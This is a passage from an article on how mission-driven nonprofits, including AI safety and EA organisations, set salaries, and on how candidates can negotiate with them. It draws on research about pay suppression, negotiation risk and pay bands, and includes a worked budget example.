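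ACE also rejected needs-based pay, the policy AIM uses. It argued that beyond food and shelter, the line between needs and wants is subjective, so employees would negotiate over it and the most confident would do best. AIM does not haggle, but any group that tends to ask for less will still be paid less. AIM tries to limit this with worked examples, and its executives have shared their own pay requests and reasoning with staff.

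A salary formula can make it harder to hire people with scarce skills. A reader of ACE's post pointed out that two jobs may be equally valuable to an organisation even though one is much harder to fill. ACE replied that if it struggled to fill a position, it might have to raise base wages for every job or change the formula.

ACE seems to have made some changes to how it sets pay since then. Animal Charity Evaluators (2024) advertised a full-time job at exactly $90,772, "according to set salary policy". But its *Communications Manager* (2026) listing offered $38.43 to $54.24 an hour depending on experience, which the original formula ignored. The top of that range is 41% above the bottom. ACE may still use a rule to place people within the range, but somebody now has to judge how much a candidate's experience is worth.

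Seven of the 20 small charities ACE surveyed had no set way of giving raises, and two gave raises only to people who asked. Nearly half told ordinary staff little or nothing about what their colleagues earned. An employee who doesn't ask for a raise at such a charity can end up earning less than colleagues without knowing it.

### Who asks for more

Experiments on job seekers help to explain why people with the same skills ask for different amounts. Hussain, Pitesa and colleagues (2024), in *Pay suppression in social impact contexts*, studied how job seekers respond when an employer emphasises how its work benefits people. Earlier research had found that candidates then accept lower wages, and had attributed this to the meaning they expected to find in the work. Hussain and colleagues suspected that candidates were also afraid to ask for more, because they thought the employer would disapprove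 of someone who seemed interested in money.

They tested this in five studies: an analysis of qualitative data, a hiring experiment with undergraduates, a field experiment in an online labour market, a simulation based on written scenarios, and a study covering many occupations. The results supported their explanation that candidates held back on pay partly because they thought asking would break an unwritten rule. In exploratory analyses, the effect appeared for money but not for other rewards.

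The fear probably applies to AI safety and EA nonprofits, which emphasise their mission in almost everything they publish. AIM's staff described something similar. The size of the effect there is harder to judge, because an undergraduate or an online worker has less bargaining power than an engineer with a $220,000 offer, and people who already know the field may have a better idea of what its employers tolerate. Some of the fear may also be justified. According to Texas McCombs' *You May Be Guilting Yourself Short in Salary Negotiations*, the researchers think that managers can be biased against candidates who ask about material rewards, and they recommend setting pay by objective criteria instead of negotiation.

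Employers can also influence who asks by saying whether pay is negotiable. Andreas Leibbrandt and John List tested this in *Do Women Avoid Salary Negotiations?*, a field experiment published in 2015 with nearly 2,500 job seekers in the United States. When the job description didn't say whether pay was negotiable, men were more likely to ask for higher pay, and women were more likely to signal that they would work for less. When it said pay was negotiable, the difference disappeared.

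The jobs were administrative, so the result may not hold for senior researchers, and equal rates of asking do not guarantee equal pay. But a small nonprofit can copy the method by adding one sentence to an advert. Not saying whether pay is negotiable is probably the least fair option, because candidates then have to guess, and those who know someone at the organisation can guess better.

Another remedy, telling women to negotiate more often, may not work. *Knowing When to Ask* (Christine Exley, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played workers or firms. Workers who were free to choose could accept a suggested wage or negotiate. Women mostly negotiated when it would pay off and avoided it when they would have lost money, and men chose about equally well. Making women negotiate every time did not help them.

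That result depends on negotiations that can leave the worker worse off. If an employer has published a pay band and would never reduce an offer because a candidate asked a question, the engineer has little to lose by asking, and the experiment has little bearing on her decision. It is more relevant at a very small organisation, where she may have to work every day with the person she bargained against. Her reluctance there may come from something she has noticed about the employer, which general advice to always negotiate doesn't take into account.

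### Who applies when a job offers more

Two field experiments on community health jobs in Africa tested whether better rewards attract less altruistic people, with conflicting results.

Erika Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) reports an experiment in Uganda that varied how much people expected to earn in a new job as a village health promoter. Higher expected earnings brought in more applicants and made the post more likely to be filled. But people also took the higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community, and those with the strongest social motives were less likely to apply. This was a loss because the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

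In Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues varied how recruitment materials for a new government health job described its career prospects. Their 2020 paper, *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, found that emphasising career benefits attracted applicants who were less altruistic on average. This difference appeared only among the less talented applicants. The additional applicants who were good enough to hire were more talented than the others and just as altruistic. They did better work, and child malnutrition fell by 25% as a result.

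The two results may differ because of what applicants knew and how employers chose among them. The job in Uganda was new, so people used the pay to guess what it was like. Applicants to an established AI safety nonprofit can read its research and talk to its staff, so they have less need to guess. A new organisation that few people have heard of is closer to the Ugandan case. The Zambian result suggests that careful selection can remove the less suitable people whom better rewards attract, which is encouraging for employers that test candidates carefully, as many EA organisations do. But the Zambian experiment varied career prospects rather than salary, and neither experiment involved researchers choosing between a nonprofit and a technology company.

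Even if low pay selected the most altruistic applicants, it might do little to select those who care about effectiveness. A commenter on *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* reported survey research finding that altruism and concern for effectiveness are separate traits and not strongly related.

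## How should a candidate negotiate with a mission-driven employer?

Many people never try to negotiate a job offer. 80,000 Hours' *How to actually get a job*, part of its current career guide, encourages negotiating in most cases, but only after the employer has made an offer. It advises against negotiating highly standardised offers, such as those for many government jobs, because the employer can't change the contract. It also warns that negotiating is risky for someone with no good alternative.

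By the time an employer makes an offer, it has usually spent months and many thousands of dollars on hiring, and its first choice is probably much better than the runner-up. It is therefore unlikely to let her go elsewhere over a 5% increase, and even less likely to withdraw the offer because she asked politely. The raise could cost the employer much more, however, if it leads her colleagues to ask for more too.

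This is general job advice, and the footnote can matter a great deal at EA nonprofits. AIM, which has nearly flat pay, lost preferred candidates over gaps of only about 10% of the £49,000 median salary given in its *Public service announcement*. The argument about the runner-up fits other employers better. GiveWell's *Senior Recruiter, Research*, a 2026 job advert, says that fewer than one in a thousand applicants for senior research roles get an offer. A modest request is unlikely to make such an employer restart its search. A junior candidate who narrowly beat two other finalists has less bargaining power.

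### How risky is it to ask?

Candidates tend to overestimate the risk of losing an offer by negotiating. *But what if I lose the offer?* (Hart, Bear and Ren, 2024) reports seven studies with 3,338 participants. On a seven-point scale, candidates rated the likelihood of losing a deal by negotiating at about 4.6, while managers rated it at about 3.5. When the experiments let candidates choose whether to negotiate, about 46% accepted the offer as it was.

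Most managers in a survey reported by George Mason University (2024) had never withdrawn an offer. On average, the managers had made 26.9 offers in their careers and withdrawn 1.73 of them after a candidate negotiated. That is about 6%, but the total includes offers that nobody tried to negotiate. If half the candidates negotiated, the withdrawal rate for negotiated offers would be about 13%. The figures also don't distinguish polite requests from ultimatums.

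*Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) followed job seekers in the US technology sector. In the group that received neither encouragement nor discounted coaching, 48% of people with offers tried to negotiate, and 48% of those who tried got better pay. The average improvement was 13.9%, or $34,817 a year. Only 1.9% reported ever having suffered a backlash, such as an angry reaction or a withdrawn offer, but the question was optional and most people skipped it.

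A nonprofit candidate should expect a smaller raise than those in the study, where pay included shares and bonuses. The study's test of encouragement is probably more relevant to her. Cullen and colleagues showed randomly chosen job seekers a short message encouraging them to negotiate. The share who tried rose from 53.7% to 61.0%, and the share whose pay improved rose from 30.3% to 36.8%, so most of the extra attempts seem to have worked. A discount of at least 80% on professional coaching had no significant effect on how many people negotiated. Apparently, many candidates need to know they are allowed to negotiate more than they need lessons in how to do it.

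### Preparing and making the request

A candidate should work out her reservation pay, the lowest salary she would accept, before the offer arrives. She can start by budgeting for rent, tax, debts, dependants and regular savings, including enough to live on for a few months if the employer loses its funding. Then she should decide what salary would make this job better than her best alternative. The higher of the two figures is her reservation pay, and she doesn't need to tell the employer this figure.

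Next she needs evidence of what similar jobs pay. Current adverts are usually the best source, and Form 990s help mainly with senior roles. She should read each advert on the employer's own site, because copies go out of date. One outside job board lists METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role at $250,000 to $450,000, more than 10% below the range on METR's own listings in 2026.

Salary comparisons work best when the employer accepts them as fair. 2i2c's *Compensation philosophy* describes how the nonprofit compares its salaries with those for similar roles at other nonprofits doing technical or research work, so a candidate there would do better to cite those nonprofits than Google. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How to Negotiate a Higher Nonprofit Salary* (2016) describes a children's home director who compared his employer with 12 similar agencies. His was the fifth largest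 of the 13, but his pay ranked tenth. He asked for the average salary, 16% more than he earned, and got it. He had already run the home for four years, so a new hire with the same data might have been less persuasive.

Some recruiters distrust candidates who talk about money. Singapore Management University's *Study reveals hiring bias if candidates ask about pay* describes 2020 research on this bias. People tend to assume that a candidate wants either the money or the work, although workers whose practical needs are met often enjoy their jobs more. It is therefore safer for a candidate to negotiate after an offer, when the employer has already decided to hire her. If the advert gives no salary, she can still ask for the range before spending days on work tests, since that is a request for information.

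A candidate's offer to work for less can also backfire if made during the application. In *Would I be doing something wrong significantly undercutting other potential hires?*, a job seeker in Johannesburg who could live on about $15,000 a year asked whether to mention this when applying for jobs paying $40,000 to $100,000. An employer replied that they would rather choose on talent and leave salary to the last step, partly because a low-paid employee is tempting to keep even when the work is poor.

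When a candidate receives an offer, she should thank the employer, say she wants the job if she does, and ask for the full terms in writing before accepting. About 40% of the offers in the study by Cullen and colleagues were verbal, and an employer can withdraw a verbal offer more easily than a written one. Then she can ask, "How did you arrive at this figure, and is there any flexibility in it?" She can use the answer to decide whether to discuss the salary, her level or something else.

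She should then make one request that covers everything she wants, with a figure and a reason. The manager may need approval from a director or a board, and would be annoyed to get it for one change and then hear about another. The Chronicle quotes a consultant who suggests listing three to five things to improve and being ready to give one up. That is fine if she wants all of them, but adding items just to concede them would mildly deceive people she hopes to work with.

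The offer letter or a confirming email should record everything the candidate and employer agree on, including the salary, level, hours, location, start date and any review, because the manager who made a promise may have left by the time it is due.

### Matching the request to the pay policy

If the employer uses pay bands, the candidate should check her level before negotiating her salary within it. Seven Pillars, a newsletter by an NGO worker, calls the grade the main thing to negotiate and advises raising it before accepting. The gap between the two bands in METR's *Head of People* advert shows how much this can be worth. She can ask what people at the next level do that people at hers don't, and point to any such work she has already done. A higher level also brings higher expectations, so she should seek one only if she wants the job that goes with it.

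If the employer sets salaries at a discount to industry pay, a candidate can negotiate with evidence of what a company would pay her. A written offer is strong evidence, but she can also use adverts for similar jobs or her previous pay. If she was underpaid in her last job, she should rely on adverts and decline to give her old salary. She should also ask whether the employer's estimate of industry pay includes shares.

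Under needs-based pay, a candidate should work out what she actually needs and ask for that amount. She has no reason to pad the figure if the employer has promised not to bargain. Candidates commonly confuse take-home pay with salary. In London, a candidate who needs £42,000 a year after tax has to ask for roughly £54,000, and more if she has a student loan or pays into a pension. AIM's operations team helps staff with this conversion. AIM advises founders of its charities to start from their needs too. They can put off some long-term saving in the first year, but shouldn't go into debt.

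Some employers fix the salary completely. GiveWell's recruiter job pays $149,600 in New York or the San Francisco Bay Area and $136,000 elsewhere in the United States. Coefficient Giving describes its pay system as "data-driven rather than negotiation-driven". A candidate can still ask about other terms. For the recruiter job, GiveWell allows flexible hours, remote or office work and a moderately later start date. 80,000 Hours suggests asking to join a particular team, to work on particular skills or for donation matching. Candidates may find these requests easier, since Hussain and colleagues found that the fear of asking applied only to money.

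Benefits are often the same for all staff, but a candidate should count them before deciding that an offer is low. Coefficient Giving pays 15% of salary into a retirement account, up to $24,500 a year, and GiveWell pays 5%. On a salary of $150,000, the difference is $15,000 a year, as much as many people hope to gain by negotiating.

If the employer can't pay more yet, the candidate can ask for a pay review on a set date. Eaton suggests three, six or nine months after starting in *How to Make a Counter Offer During a Salary Negotiation*. She once took a nonprofit job for less than she wanted because the hiring team told her that raises were a priority, and she got three in three years. Not every employer will be as reliable, and a review may not lead to a raise, so the candidate should also ask what they would need to achieve to get one and have that written down along with the date.

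Someone applying for an individual grant has to include costs that an employer would normally cover. WashU's *Negotiating Job Offers* estimates that benefits can add 25% to 40% to the value of a salary. An invented budget for a researcher in the United States who wants the equivalent of a $110,000 job might look like this:

| Item | Cost for one year |
|---|---|
| Pay | $110,000 |
| Employer's share of Social Security and Medicare tax | $8,400 |
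| Health insurance | $9,000 |
| Retirement contribution | $5,500 |
| Desk in a shared office | $6,000 |
| Total | $138,900 |

The total is 26% more than the salary. Tax rules for grants vary, so she should check which taxes she would owe. Listing these costs separately also helps a grantmaker who compares stipends with 70% of industry pay, because an unexplained request for $138,900 looks like a request for a much higher salary.

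### A worked example

A nonprofit offers Daniel, an invented candidate, $170,000 for a job with a pay band of $150,000 to $250,000. He has found three comparable jobs that pay about $190,000. His budget, including savings, requires $140,000, but he would rather stay in his current job than move for less than $160,000, so $160,000 is his reservation pay.

He decides to ask for $190,000. The band goes much higher, but he has no evidence that he belongs near the top, and $190,000 is still in its lower half. He has already asked how the nonprofit set the figure and learned that there is some flexibility. He writes:

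> Thank you for the offer. I'd like to do this job, and talking to the team made me more sure of that. Before I accept, could you raise the salary to $190,000? I found three current adverts for similar roles at nonprofits of about your size, and they offer around that much. I've also spent two years running the kind of project you described. If you can't offer that, it would help to know what would put someone at that point in the band.

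If the employer says yes, he thanks them, asks for a revised offer letter and accepts. Asking for another $5,000 at this point would suggest that his reasons for $190,000 were never serious.

Suppose they offer $178,000 instead. That is $18,000 above his reservation pay, so he should take the job unless he has learned something else that puts him off. He could ask for a review after six months and for a written description of the work that would justify $190,000. He shouldn't reopen the salary negotiation without new evidence.

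If the employer says no, $170,000 is still enough for him. He can ask whether his level is right or whether he could start a month later, and then accept without resentment. If the offer had been $155,000 and the employer had refused to raise it, he would have had to turn the job down. He could have truthfully told them so, because he had worked out his limit before he knew the offer.

If the nonprofit withdrew the offer, Daniel would lose a job worth $10,000 a year more to him than staying where he is. A 6% risk of that is an expected loss of $600, and a 13% risk is an expected loss of $1,300. An even chance of a $10,000 raise is worth $5,000, so he should ask for it.

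Suppose he is unemployed and would accept $90,000. Losing the offer would cost him the equivalent of $80,000, so a 6% risk has an expected cost of $4,800 and a 13% risk has an expected cost of $10,400. He would barely break even by asking at the lower risk and would lose on average at the higher one. This is why 80,000 Hours is cautious about negotiating without an alternative. The real risk from a polite question is probably lower than either percentage, as EMBL's *Negotiating a non-academic job offer* (2024) also suggests. He could still ask whether the salary is flexible and stop if it isn't.

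### Being honest about other offers

Technology workers are often advised to get several companies to bid against each other. A commenter on *Salary Negotiation for Earning to Give* described how Facebook and Google outbid each other three times before Google matched Facebook's last offer. He advised stalling one company while hurrying the others, and never sounding so positive that there was no room left to negotiate.

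A bidding war is a poor model for negotiating with two AI safety nonprofits, because the same funder may be paying for both offers. A candidate with two offers can tell the employer she prefers about the other one, once, and say what it would take for her to accept. If she means it, saying "I'll accept this week if you can offer $185,000" helps the manager, who then knows that the extra money will secure the hire.

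A candidate with another offer should describe it accurately, separating salary from shares and bonuses. She shouldn't invent an offer, imply that she will take one she has already ruled out, or negotiate with an employer she has decided to refuse. Boston University's *Negotiating Your Offer* gives its public health students the same advice because their field is small, and AI safety is even smaller. If she would rather not name the other employer, she can say so and still give the figure.

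### When money is short

If an employer says it can't afford more, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's consultant suggests pointing to a recent rise in revenue. That can mislead at a nonprofit that depends on grants, because a large grant may be meant for one project or have to last three years. A candidate would do better to ask how many months of spending the organisation can cover with the money it has, and whether the obstacle is this year's budget or fairness to other staff. The candidate needs to know how long the money will last anyway, because it affects how secure the job is.

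If the problem is this year's budget, they could agree on $170,000 now and $180,000 once a particular grant arrives, with a date for reviewing the salary if it doesn't. If the problem is fairness to colleagues, more money for her alone won't be possible, but she can ask about her level or other terms. Shorter hours are an option, but working 90% of full-time hours for $170,000 is the same rate of pay as about $189,000 full time, and the nonprofit loses a tenth of her work.

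A candidate may decide that the money would do more good if the employer kept it. If she can afford to, she can accept the lower offer, or agree on the full salary and waive part of it. If the offer is below the lowest pay she would accept, she should decline and explain why, so that the employer knows it lost her because of the salary.
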